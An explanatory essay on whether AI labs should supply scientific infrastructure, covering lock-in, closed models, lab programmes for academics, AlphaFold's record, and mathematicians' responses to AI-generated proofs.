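# Should AI Labs Become Providers of Scientific Infrastructure?

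## What AI labs supply to science and when it becomes infrastructure

AI labs are companies that train the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Although they are called labs, they do most of their work on computers rather than through physical experiments. They began by selling scientists the same chatbots they sold to everyone else. Since then they have built products for scientists, given subscriptions to universities, published scientific results of their own and supplied models to US national laboratories. OpenAI wrote of turning AI "from tool to national strategic scientific infrastructure" in *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026). Whether that would be good depends a lot on what "infrastructure" means.

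### Three tests for infrastructure

Shared resources such as databases, instruments, software, repositories and computing become scientific infrastructure when many researchers have built them into their daily work and cannot easily replace them.

The Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other large molecules, passes all of them. Structural biologists around the world have deposited their results there since 1971, journals require them to do so, and much other software relies on its identifiers. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures, on the archive. Anyone can download and copy the files, but a copy would lack the new deposits, the curators who check them and the agreement among biologists to use this archive and no other, all of which would take decades to rebuild.

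An ordinary microscope fails. Its users may depend on it every day, but only a handful of people share it, and if it breaks they can buy another, quite possibly from a different maker. It also goes on working if the maker goes bankrupt. (A national centre for electron microscopy is another matter: hundreds of groups book time there on machines that they could not afford themselves.)

A chatbot subscription is harder to classify. It clearly has enough users, and the surveys below suggest that many scientists work with it daily. For simple purposes, though, it is easy to replace. A researcher who asks ChatGPT to explain a paper can put the same question to Claude. It becomes harder to replace as a research group accumulates stored projects, code written to call a particular model, or measurements that depend on how that model behaved. The same subscription can therefore be a convenience for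 one group and infrastructure for another. Unlike the microscope, it also stops working if the seller discontinues it.

None of the tests asks who owns the resource. A company can own infrastructure, and in science companies often have.

### Closed models, snapshots and lock-in

How hard a model is to replace depends first on whether it is closed or open-weight. People can use a closed model, such as the main versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, only through its owner's service. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, and run the model on other machines. The owner cannot take a downloaded copy back, but the user has to find the hardware to run it, which is expensive for the largest models.

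A product name covers a series of models, so it doesn't identify the version a scientist used. OpenAI ran its writing tool for scientists on GPT-5.2 in January 2026 and offered academics GPT-5.6 in July. By mid-November, OpenAI's research news page, *Science*, was crediting GPT-6 Astra with help on a physics proof. Someone who wrote "we used ChatGPT" in a methods section that year could have meant any of these. Repeating an analysis requires the exact, dated version that produced it, called a snapshot. Companies retire a snapshot by first announcing its retirement (deprecation) and then switching it off (shutdown). After shutdown, nobody outside the company can run a closed model again, whereas an open-weight snapshot can still be run as long as somebody keeps the file.

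Switching cost is the money, time and work a user would lose by moving to another provider. If rewriting code, testing it again and retraining staff would cost a research group $10,000, its provider can charge nearly $10,000 more than an equally good rival over the life of the project before the group would save money by switching. A user is locked in when switching costs let the provider worsen its terms without losing the customer. Besides higher prices, a locked-in user may put up with tighter usage limits or a shutdown at a bad moment.

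OpenAI's Prism is a small example of a lab supplying a research tool and then deciding to close it. OpenAI's *Introducing Prism* (2026), published at the launch on 27 January, described a free online workspace for writing papers in LaTeX, the typesetting language that most mathematicians and physicists use, with a model that could see the whole draft, including its equations and references. OpenAI had built it on Crixet, an existing LaTeX platform that it bought. HKUST Library's *Prism*, a guide for researchers in Hong Kong, recommended it as a "compelling free alternative" for people on the free tier of Overleaf, the established LaTeX editor. In early November, the Japanese software site 窓の杜 reported in *OpenAI、科学論文執筆環境「Prism」を2027年1月1日で終了* (2026) that OpenAI would close Prism on 1 January 2027 and delete its data afterwards. Users have to export whatever they want to keep, and OpenAI has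 written a guide for moving to Codex, its coding product.

Prism will have lasted a little over eleven months. The damage looks limited, mainly because nobody owns LaTeX and other editors can open an exported project, which is a compressed folder of ordinary files. But according to OpenAI's *Troubleshooting and Getting Help in Prism*, exports left out co-authors' comments on a draft, and Prism had no link to Git, which many groups use to keep copies of their files synchronised. A team could therefore lose the discussion of a paper it was still revising. By the third test, Prism was never infrastructure. A similar product with its own file format might have been, and its closure would have done its users much more damage.

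### Seller, publisher and host

AI labs can take three roles in science, and each brings a different kind of control.

An AI lab that sells a tool sets the price, decides who may buy it and chooses which model versions stay available. Scientists still choose their questions and methods, and can stop using the tool if it is easy to replace. Companies that sell reagents or statistical software are in roughly the same position, except that they rarely change a product after a customer has bought it.

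As a publisher of results, a lab controls what other people learn, and when. On 26 October 2026, after a much larger release of mathematics manuscripts earlier that month, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced "three new discoveries". One concerned the Kakeya conjecture in geometry and analysis. Another showed that the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a common assumption about how slowly computers must solve certain problems, is false. The third concerned the mathematical existence of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together. OpenAI called the manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to act as shepherds, organising groups to work out what the results mean. A lab that publishes results also decides how much to release about their provenance, meaning whose ideas and which data,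 model and prompts lay behind them. Its decisions affect people who are not its customers, such as a mathematician who has never used ChatGPT but may find that OpenAI has published the theorem they were working on.

An AI lab that hosts the environment where research is done controls the defaults. The clearest example is Claude Science, which Anthropic released in a test version on 30 June 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) presents a single app for "all stages" of a scientist's work. A researcher types a question in plain language. A coordinating agent (a model that carries out a series of steps by itself) then hands parts of the job to specialist agents, which search more than 60 scientific databases, including the Protein Data Bank, or call specialised biology models such as Evo 2 and Boltz-2. The app writes the code, submits large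 jobs to the research laboratory's own computing cluster after asking permission, and draws the figures, while another agent checks citations and calculations. The app's builder decides which database the agents try first, which specialised model is easy to use and what counts as a check. Scientists can change a lot of this by connecting their own tools, but many people leave defaults alone.

How much a host can keep depends on the design. Anthropic's app, Claude Science, runs on the laboratory's own machines, so big datasets stay where they are and only the context for each step goes to Claude. Each figure comes with its code, software environment and full message history. A group that left Claude Science would keep this record of its past work but lose the agents that produced it. Rosalind Workbench, OpenAI's counterpart for the life sciences, runs inside ChatGPT. It also attaches provenance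 to each result, but Torres (2026) pointed out in *No. 024*, a newsletter on AI in research, that a single closed vendor runs the entire system.

Hosts also see what scientists are doing. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google and its partner universities, states that frontier AI labs "hold real-time telemetry on how researchers actually use models". Funding agencies and journals have nothing comparable, since they see a project only when somebody applies for a grant or submits a paper.

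AI companies describe their systems both as instruments for scientists and as discoverers. Webex's *Discovery & AI*, a speaker page for a talk by Kevin Weil, who led the OpenAI for Science team, says he was building "the next great scientific instrument". An instrument implies that somebody else makes the discovery. In July 2026 OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* similarly described a strategy "not to decide which scientific problems deserve attention". But on 23 September Anthropic said that a system of 950 Claude agents had made the first discovery of its new molecular biology laboratory, where agents read the literature and form hypotheses and human scientists test them by experiment. *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ*, an article in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, says AI companies now present their systems as discoverers rather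 than as tools like the microscope. Some of the people it covers find this at odds with how science works, since new knowledge usually comes out of collaboration and a growing stock of tools.

Both descriptions can be sincere, because a company can sell an instrument and also use it. But people expect an instrument maker to keep the instrument running and a discoverer to compete for credit.

### What the labs offer in late 2026

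OpenAI has the largest set of programmes, and they have changed quickly. OpenAI for Science no longer exists as a separate team, though its work has continued under other names. Weil left in April 2026, and The Decoder's *OpenAI loses three executives in one swoop* reported that the company was dividing his division among other research teams and moving Prism's staff to Codex.

OpenAI's main offer to universities is ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, which it announced on 29 July 2026 with a target of 100,000 free places through 2027. Participants would get a year of access roughly equal to the $200-a-month Pro plan, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026). More than 13,000 people applied in the first wave, requesting up to 65,000 places for themselves and their collaborators, and OpenAI decided to choose the first 10,000 by lottery. On 16 November,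 OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists* doubled the target to 200,000. The new round offers 50,000 first-come, first-served grants, each giving the recipient and up to two collaborators ChatGPT Plus, a lower tier than Pro. About 20,000 researchers in 33 countries had joined by the time of that announcement, according to *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西.

The programme is part of OpenAI's commitment of more than $250 million through 2027 to support outside research. The commitment also covers OpenAI's work with the national laboratories and NextGenAI, a $50 million scheme for research institutions. A year of 100,000 Pro subscriptions would cost $240 million at list price. Much of the commitment is therefore probably access counted at its retail price, which costs OpenAI less than the same amount in cash grants would.

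OpenAI made its commitments to the national laboratories in July 2026 as part of the Genesis Mission, the US Department of Energy's programme for AI in science. They include $4 million of access to Codex for about 2,000 researchers, or about $2,000 each, and $3 million of support for two large campaigns, one of which will look for better superconductors. Participating researchers can also buy up to $10 million of usage for $2.5 million, a 75% discount. Separately, OpenAI has put reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, as a shared resource for the laboratories of the National Nuclear Security Administration. This is the closest thing on OpenAI's list to infrastructure in the older sense, because several institutions share it and it runs on a large public machine.

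Anthropic's offer is smaller and leans towards biology. Besides Claude Science, Anthropic opened 10,000 seats for scientists on 27 August 2026. Heads of research groups at academic and nonprofit institutions can sign up and add their staff. Standard seats are free and larger ones cost $15 a month. Anthropic's grant programme, AI for Science, gives projects up to $50,000 in credits, and at the same time the company widened it from mostly biological work to other fields. Universities have also started to distribute the tools, a small administrative step that can make them part of researchers' daily work. Harvard told its researchers in *Claude Science now available* (2026) that anyone with a university Claude licence could install the app and sign in with their ordinary Harvard account.

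In August 2026, Google released Co-Scientist, which generates and ranks research hypotheses. Torres noted that with this release, all three leading labs had a product line under a scientific brand. Microsoft had announced Microsoft Discovery, a platform for research teams, in May 2025, and aimed it mainly at companies' research departments.

Most of the free access is temporary. OpenAI's first offer was for a year. Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* (2026) describes its prices as promotional and limited in time, and Anthropic may return a group to standard pricing after 90 days without activity. Labs have a commercial reason to be generous at the start. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026) suggested that if a few members of a department use ChatGPT for free, their colleagues may follow and pay for it. Free trials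 are normal, and scientists do benefit from a year of free access to a strong model. How much the renewal price affects a research group will depend on how much the group has built on the service by then.

### How much scientists use them

OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026), the source of the most quoted figures, reports that about 1.3 million people a week were using ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics in January 2026. They sent nearly 8.4 million messages a week, up 47% from 5.7 million over the course of 2025. OpenAI produced these figures itself from a random sample of anonymised conversations, counting a message as advanced if it was oriented towards research and needed graduate-level or research-level expertise to answer well. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis because they don't have the conversations.

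The definition is based on the message, not the sender, so the 1.3 million figure includes doctoral students and engineers as well as faculty and is not a count of scientists. The average is modest, about six and a half messages per person per week. OpenAI repeated both figures unchanged in its July announcement, so they are best read as January data.

Committed users look very different. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied 1,819 scientists in OpenAI's free programme who had sent more than half a million scientific messages, roughly 300 each, during a pilot that began in July. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages. About 68% of the scientists had sent at least three messages to explore or refine research ideas. In a survey of 251 of the scientists, respondents estimated that they worked about 1.9 times as fast with AI as without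 it, but around 45% said that the time they spent checking and correcting answers limited its value.

This study's findings warrant caution, partly because all three of its authors work for OpenAI, one as a paid contractor. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026) collected criticisms from outside researchers, who said that the participants had signed up because AI interested them and that software sorted the messages without any person reading them. This protected privacy but meant nobody could check the sorting. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville doubted the reported speed-up in particular, arguing that people judge their own productivity badly, especially if they are AI enthusiasts.

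Google's figures support the same conclusion. Codreanu and colleagues combined 15 million interactions with Gemini, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models and a survey of over 600 scientists. Nearly half of those surveyed used some form of AI every day, and they reported saving almost seven hours a week. They used specialised models, such as those that predict protein structures, about as much as coding assistants. They used general chatbots for writing, coding and general analysis, and specialised models for prediction and simulation. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) draws on 207,000 research sessions with Claude.

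All of these studies come from companies that sell the products they studied, though Google's had co-authors at several universities. Even if we discount their findings heavily for this, AI tools as a group pass the first test for infrastructure and are well on the way to passing the second. High usage is weak evidence on the third, because scientists may be able to quickly drop a service they use every day, yet depend on a model snapshot they use twice a year for an analysis that nothing else can reproduce.

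### Three positions

There are three competing views on what AI labs should do next. The first is that they should supply science with tools and results as widely as they can, because they have the most capable models and every delay in discovery does harm. The second is that labs may sell instruments, but researchers should keep directing discovery, including choosing the questions and judging the answers. The third is that governments or scientific communities should own the core AI systems that research comes to depend on, much as public funders now sustain the Protein Data Bank.

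## The case for AI labs as suppliers of tools and results

People who want AI labs to supply tools and results widely make four arguments, about computing power, access, publication and delay. These don't all justify the same thing, so a good reason for a lab to publish its results may not be a reason for it to run the software other people use for research.

### The four arguments

Only a few companies can afford to train the most capable general models. *Do Not Disturb My Circles* (Dubach, 2026), a blog essay mostly critical of the labs, gives estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and more than $500 million for a single training run of OpenAI's later Orion model. By comparison, the first round of the US government's Genesis Mission came to $320 million. On this argument, scientists would have no equivalent models if the labs kept their best ones to themselves or sold them only to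 businesses.

One argument for AI labs as suppliers is that they can widen access to scientific tools. A grant usually takes months to win and tends to go to people who have won one before, while a free account takes minutes to open. When OpenAI announced free access for academics, it argued that frontier AI should benefit more than "a few companies and well-resourced labs". The best example is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold. The paper *AlphaFold* (Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues, 2025) reports more than a million users of the AlphaFold database in low- and middle-income countries. It also describes two Turkish undergraduates, Alper and Taner Karagöl, who taught themselves structural biology from online AlphaFold tutorials during the pandemic and have since published 15 papers.

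Published results can also be used by any number of researchers without running out. In March 2026 the partners who run the AlphaFold database added predictions of protein complexes (proteins bound to one another). According to EMBL's *Millions of protein complexes added to AlphaFold database*, recreating the data would take about 17 million hours on graphics processors. Other researchers don't have to repeat that computing, which would cost $17 million even at $1 an hour.

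One argument for supplying tools and results is that delaying discoveries also delays their benefits. OpenAI links research to new medicines, technologies and industries. If AI brings an effective treatment forward by a year, it helps everyone who would otherwise have died or suffered in that year, and withholding the tools does harm on a similar scale. Discoveries also build on earlier ones, so one delay can cause others.

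### AlphaFold as the precedent

Hassabis and colleagues present AlphaFold as a model for speeding up other sciences with AI. It is the longest-running test of what happens when an AI lab gives scientists something valuable.

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. According to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026), working out one shape by experiment takes months or years and can cost $100,000 or more. Structural biologists have solved the shapes of about 130,000 distinct proteins this way since the 1970s, while databases list the amino-acid sequences of hundreds of millions. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its sequence in minutes or hours and gives a confidence score for each part of the chain. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 easily won CASP, a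 blind contest to predict structures that experimenters have solved but not yet released.

DeepMind first planned an ordinary prediction server, where biologists would submit one sequence at a time and receive a structure by email. Dubach retells a scene from the documentary *The Thinking Game* in which Demis Hassabis, then head of DeepMind, does some arithmetic on his phone during a meeting and realises that predicting the structure of every known protein would be less work.

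DeepMind partnered with the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), a public institute within the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, to host the predictions. EMBL-EBI runs more than 40 data resources and helps to run UniProt, the standard catalogue of protein sequences. They opened the AlphaFold Database in July 2021 with several hundred thousand structures and had expanded it to more than 200 million a year later. Version 6, from October 2025, raised the total to 241,070,489, according to EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database release notes*. The March 2026 update added 1.7 million complexes. The database's licence lets anyone, including companies, use the data if they give credit. The code is also open, so biologists can predict structures for proteins missing from the database.

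In March 2026, EMBL put the number of AlphaFold database users at 3.4 million. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025* (Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues, 2025) had reported 4,501,953 website users four months earlier, so the two must count users differently. Both figures probably include many students and people who looked only once. The database has still become infrastructure, because other major biological databases and the usual programs for viewing molecules have integrated its predictions.

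The AlphaFold Database has also needed upkeep since its release, because UniProt's curators keep correcting sequences, and a prediction from an outdated sequence may be wrong. *The Aging of the AlphaFold Database* (Tsitsa, Conev and colleagues, 2025) found that 631 of the database's 20,504 full-length human entries, about 3%, conflicted with UniProt's June 2025 release. Bertoni and colleagues, some of whom run the database, acknowledged that it had fallen several years behind. Version 6 caught up by removing 39 million entries and adding 66 million. DeepMind and EMBL-EBI renewed their partnership at the same time, though EMBL's announcement didn't specify how long it would last or its budget.

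### What AlphaFold changed in research

Hill and Stein measured AlphaFold's effect by comparing proteins whose structures experimenters had already solved with those whose structures were unknown. Solved proteins made up 8% of the 570,000 well-documented proteins in the study. The predictions added little for these and a great deal for the rest. After the predictions became available in July 2021, research on unsolved proteins grew by 15 to 40% relative to research on solved ones, as expected if the predictions were useful.

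Kellogg Insight's *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight* gives the example of a group studying reproduction in zebrafish. The group had identified a key protein but lacked the expertise to determine its structure, and would have had to wait for somebody else to do so. With AlphaFold's prediction, it could design further experiments, which it eventually published in *Cell*. Hill and Stein's estimate is relative, however, so some of the increase may come from researchers shifting their attention from solved proteins to unsolved ones rather than from additional research.

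Biologists kept solving structures by experiment at almost the same rate as before, although many now started from a prediction. Hill and Stein also found no increase in early tests of potential drugs against the newly predicted proteins during the first three years. Those data are noisy and leave out whatever drug companies keep private, so a benefit may already exist or may still come.

Hassabis and colleagues cite a more favourable analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, which studies innovation policy. It suggested that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more novel experimental structures. That is compatible with a flat total, partly because novel structures are only some of the total. Hill and Stein also cite work by Yu showing that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold, and they might have submitted more novel structures than others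 even without it.

The choice of comparison matters for patents too. Hassabis and colleagues write that patents are significantly more likely to cite AlphaFold-linked research than typical work in structural biology. The Innovation Growth Lab (2025) put the increase at 22.6 to 34.2%, but described this as similar to the increase for other frontier developments. By this measure, AlphaFold looks like a very good new method, but not an unprecedented one.

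*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) compares AlphaFold with cryo-electron microscopy, a way of imaging frozen molecules that came out of academic instrument-building. Cryo-electron microscopy changed how experimenters worked across structural biology, whereas AlphaFold introduced new concepts mainly among computational researchers. Elsewhere, AlphaFold mainly revived nearly dormant lines of work by supplying structures that cryo-electron microscopy could not. That is a large benefit from a free resource, but universities have produced shared tools of comparable importance without an AI lab.

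### How open the successors are

AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and the small molecules that make up most drugs, so it is far more valuable to a drug company than its predecessor. DeepMind developed it with Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company it had launched in 2021. They published it in *Nature* in May 2024 without the code. Outside scientists could get predictions from a web server for non-commercial work, but could not inspect or adapt the program.

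DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's inference code, which runs the trained model, that November. According to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*, DeepMind also made the trained parameters available for academic research, and independent groups have since developed their own versions. A start-up can therefore use AlphaFold 2's predictions freely but needs one of these independent versions for commercial work of the kind AlphaFold 3 does.

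Isomorphic Labs has gone further in the same direction. Dubach reports that the company's drug design engine scored 50% on the hardest tests of predicting how proteins bind small molecules, against 23% for AlphaFold 3. Isomorphic uses the engine in its own drug programmes and appears not to have released it, even to academics. It has a commercial reason to withhold the engine, because drug development is expensive and companies recover the money through exclusive rights. Scientific American reports that Hassabis's decision to give AlphaFold away caused friction inside Google because it brought prestige but little direct revenue.

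In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science work, explained that the company had organised its projects around single grand challenges for nine years, but was now concentrating on Gemini-powered systems that help scientists and eventually automate part of their research (凤凰网科技, *专注Gemini 谷歌解散AI系统AlphaFold团队*, 2026).

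The database and the server stayed up. John Moult, a co-founder of CASP, expected no serious harm "because other people are now doing it, too". Biologists could take the news calmly because they already had the predictions and the code, and a public institute was hosting the database. Users of a closed general model would have none of these safeguards if its owner lost interest.

### Hours saved and ideas waiting

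General AI tools are too new to have a record like AlphaFold's. The broadest attempt to measure what they do for science is the Google study by Codreanu and colleagues. The 637 US and UK researchers it surveyed reported saving seven hours a week and putting most of that time back into research.

They also reported new delays. According to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, and about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as physical experiments. Of those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output. Someone who saved seven hours and spent a quarter of them on checks would have a little over five left.

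Google presumably paid for most of the study. The paper calls it a "Google and Google DeepMind research effort", carried out with MIT FutureTech, a research group at MIT, and 15 of the 18 authors are affiliated with Google or DeepMind. But Google also published the backlog figures, which are less useful for selling Gemini than the figures on hours saved.

A survey like this can show how scientists experience the tools and where they think their work gets stuck, but not whether the tools help them discover more. Respondents have to guess how long a task would have taken without AI. Hall adds that the survey recruited them through online panels, where frequent AI users may be overrepresented. A stronger test would give some research groups access to the tools before others and compare what they produced. The same caution applies to OpenAI's own survey, in which Liao and colleagues found that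 98% of respondents expect AI to speed up discovery in their field.

The backlog is also hard to interpret. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the team hadn't examined the quality of the waiting hypotheses, though he suspected that many were worth considering. Suppose a laboratory can test ten ideas a year and AI gives it 50. It gains a lot if it can pick the best ten, but very little if all 50 are mediocre or it can't tell them apart. More testing capacity would help in either case, but James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories can handle only a limited range of experiments and can be prohibitively expensive.

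### Nguyen's defence of machine-made mathematics

AI labs have gone furthest in publishing their own results in mathematics, where researchers don't have to wait for physical experiments. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, declared in September 2026 that the goals of AI companies and mathematicians were severely misaligned, because the purpose of mathematics is understanding rather than a growing stock of answers. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, replied in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026).

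Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding. But he thinks new tools have always changed what counts as understanding, and even as a valid proof, from geometric construction to symbolic calculation, then numerical algorithms and computer-assisted proofs. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, took decades and fills thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Mathematicians also routinely rely on theorems they haven't fully understood. Nguyen argues that building on a machine-generated proof extends this practice, if a computer has formally verified the proof.

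It may take many people to work out what such a proof means, and Nguyen thinks this could be useful because it would force them to decide what is worth understanding. He compares the prestige of solving hard problems to that of finding longitude at sea, which once attracted enormous effort and large rewards. Today anyone can find their position with GPS, and nobody misses the old skill.

His history is largely right, and it supports publishing verified results even when nobody can yet explain them. But the classification of finite simple groups is only a partial parallel. Different people understood different parts of that proof as they wrote it, whereas a machine-generated proof may arrive before anybody understands any of it, and somebody then has to pay mathematicians to study it. GPS is also an awkward example for an AI lab, since the US government runs it and lets everyone use it for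 free. The comparison supports giving people reliable answers, but it doesn't settle who should own the system that produces them.

M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher at LMU Munich who wrote the other response, shares the medallists' view of understanding but thinks they are too easy on their own profession. Universities have long judged mathematicians by counting their papers, so it would be strange for them to blame machines for producing results very efficiently.

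### Which roles the arguments support

AlphaFold 2 is a poor example for the argument about computing power. Dubach estimates that training it took 128 Google chips about 11 days and cost under $1 million. His hourly price actually gives about $1.1 million, but a large research grant could cover either sum. Neither figure includes salaries, failed attempts or the cost of predicting 200 million structures. Still, DeepMind's advantage over universities was probably less its computing power than a strong team with years to spend on one problem. The argument is much stronger for general models, where it supports selling access, and for huge one-off calculations whose results a lab then publishes.

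Free access helps most when it goes to people who would otherwise have nothing. OpenAI limited the first round of its academic programme to recognised, degree-granting institutions with a high level of research activity. Access was already available at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and the École normale supérieure in Paris, which both have plenty of well-funded researchers. The AlphaFold Database does better because anyone can open it without applying. A free research environment could help small groups even more, because they often have no programmer to connect databases and models for them. But these groups would also find it hardest to pay or move elsewhere when the free period ended.

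Labs have good reason to publish results because everyone can use them, provided that the terms allow it. AlphaFold 2 came with a permissive licence, open code and a public host, while AlphaFold 3 had none of these at first. This reasoning gives little support to selling tools. If a lab publishes an answer but keeps the model, other scientists can use that answer but still depend on the lab for the next one.

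Delay could justify any of the three roles, but only where the work is waiting for the AI lab's contribution. If a laboratory already has more hypotheses than it can test, money for experiments may save more lives than another source of hypotheses. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes validating the coming wave of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. Delay is a stronger reason to release something already finished, and it counts against the AI labs' own secrecy. Biologists waited six months for AlphaFold 3's code, and they are still waiting for Isomorphic's better engine. Isomorphic could reply that nobody would fund its drug programmes without exclusivity. Funders may well need exclusive rights to the drugs, but it is less clear that they need exclusive use of the engine.

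It also raises doubts about what the labs work on. Hassabis told The Guardian in 2025 that, if he'd had his way, DeepMind would have left AI in the lab for longer and "done more things like AlphaFold, maybe cured cancer". Dubach concludes that the race to sell chatbots pulled people and computing away from science. He also gives the opposing view, that chatbot income helps pay for the research. Nobody has shown which effect is larger.

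None of this does much to support having labs host research environments. The best reason for them to do so is convenience. Google's *Gemini for Science* describes Science Skills, a bundle that lets AI agents use more than 30 life-science databases and tools, including the AlphaFold Database, and says it can cut complex workflows from hours to minutes. Even if this is right, a university consortium or an independent software company could build a similar environment and pay several labs for the models inside it.

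## The case for leaving discovery under researchers' direction

Mathematicians have made the fullest case that AI labs may sell tools but should not become the source of a field's results, because the dispute has gone furthest in their subject. *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (Weinreich, 2026) suggests that labs turned to mathematics before medicine or space travel for three reasons. Mathematics needs almost no physical work. It is also reputed to be extremely hard, so a model that can do it seems able to do anything. Finally, theorems have no immediate monetary value, so a company can give them away without losing profits.

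### Three appeals in four months

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) came out on 2 June. It grew out of a conference at Leiden University in September 2025, where about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists discussed the mechanisation of research. A working group of 16 then spent eight months on the text. The International Mathematical Union, the field's worldwide body, endorsed it, and 2,616 people had signed by 19 June.

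The working group described what it thinks mathematicians value and how AI threatens those values. A proof should give certainty and also show why something is true. Named people should take credit for it and answer for its mistakes. Anyone with the expertise should be able to check it without proprietary knowledge or equipment. Mathematicians should also decide the direction of their own research, and the group's worries about this value are the most relevant to labs making discoveries. It fears that questions will get priority because AI can handle them, regardless of how important experts think they are, and that universities short of money will accept lopsided partnerships with technology companies.

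The working group still left labs considerable freedom. It addressed 11 of its 23 recommendations to individual mathematicians, asking them to disclose their use of AI, take responsibility for correctness and track down earlier work that deserves credit. It addressed the rest to mathematical organisations, funders and governments. It mentioned AI companies only in a closing appeal, where it asked that their collaborations with mathematicians meet the standards mathematicians expect of colleagues. A lab could therefore produce theorems and respect the declaration, as long as people took responsibility for the results and journals reviewed them.

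The 25 Fields Medallists were much blunter about the companies. They published their declaration on 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Terence Tao of UCLA, one of the 25, posted the text on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). The medallists had discussed it for about a week, and Tao regretted that they had no time to consult other mathematicians, as the Leiden group had done. According to Weinreich, 8,000 people had signed it by late September.

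The medallists object to AI companies using mathematical problems as a benchmark, a public test of how good their models are. Solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign that somebody had found new ideas, which other people then discussed, simplified and eventually put into textbooks. Labs now rush to announce solutions without a proper write-up or credit to earlier work, and leave the rest of this process to others. The medallists think AI could improve and speed up mathematical study. They call for urgent action by mathematicians, companies and society, but don't specify what any of them should do. In a reply in Proofs and Prompts, Doğan found the complaint about misaligned goals naive, since nobody had any reason to expect a corporation to share mathematicians' aims. He is right about corporations, but a harm can be worth objecting to even if it was predictable.

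### How the Advisory Group came about

OpenAI responded to the medallists by approaching several mathematicians about an external advisory board. They agreed with the company to create an independent group instead, and invited others to join. AGMAI's *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) introduced the nine members on 21 September. They include Martin Hairer, who had signed the medallists' declaration; Timothy Gowers, a medallist who had not; and the physicist Edward Witten. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts the group.

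On the same day, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reported that an internal model, which the company had begun training only on 28 August, had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. OpenAI urgently wanted advice on how to release the results.

Because they are independent, the nine can publish their advice, offer it to any AI company and criticise the one that approached them. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, stresses that they take no money and have signed nothing that limits their public statements, apart from the obvious confidentiality requirements. He says their main aim is to represent mathematicians' interests, which a board appointed by OpenAI could hardly have claimed to do. He also had reasons not to refuse. Mathematicians who wouldn't explain how to release results properly could not then complain about bad releases,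 and OpenAI could have painted them as out-of-touch luddites.

The group has no power over any lab, and Hairer expected companies to spin whatever it said. OpenAI also limited the questions it wanted answered, stating that the group would not be responsible for advising it on the pace of its internal progress in mathematics (quoted in Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI створює консультативну групу з математики*). Jerome Buzzi, commenting on Hairer's post, doubted that the companies lacked advice. He wrote that they could easily have hired academic mathematicians to help them meet academic standards if they had been interested.

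The members raised the forbidden subject anyway. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), dated 29 September, begins by asking labs to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models that other scientists cannot use. The remaining advice is for labs that carry on regardless, and it rests on three principles:

- A lab that produces significant results should release them responsibly and as soon as possible.
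- If nobody yet understands the results, the lab must help to change that, including by paying for the work.
- Mathematicians should direct this work themselves, even though the lab produced the results and is paying.

Under the last principle, a lab shouldn't choose which efforts get its money. The group wants labs to leave that choice to existing nonprofit institutions, which already have procedures for awarding grants.

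Asking labs to stop is consistent with asking them to publish quickly, because once a lab has a proof, keeping it secret does further harm if somebody else may spend years on the same problem. The request to stop is also narrow, since the objection is to models that only the lab can use. Capucci (2026), a mathematician who welcomed the statement on Mastodon, noted its suggestion that labs would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equitable access to frontier models.

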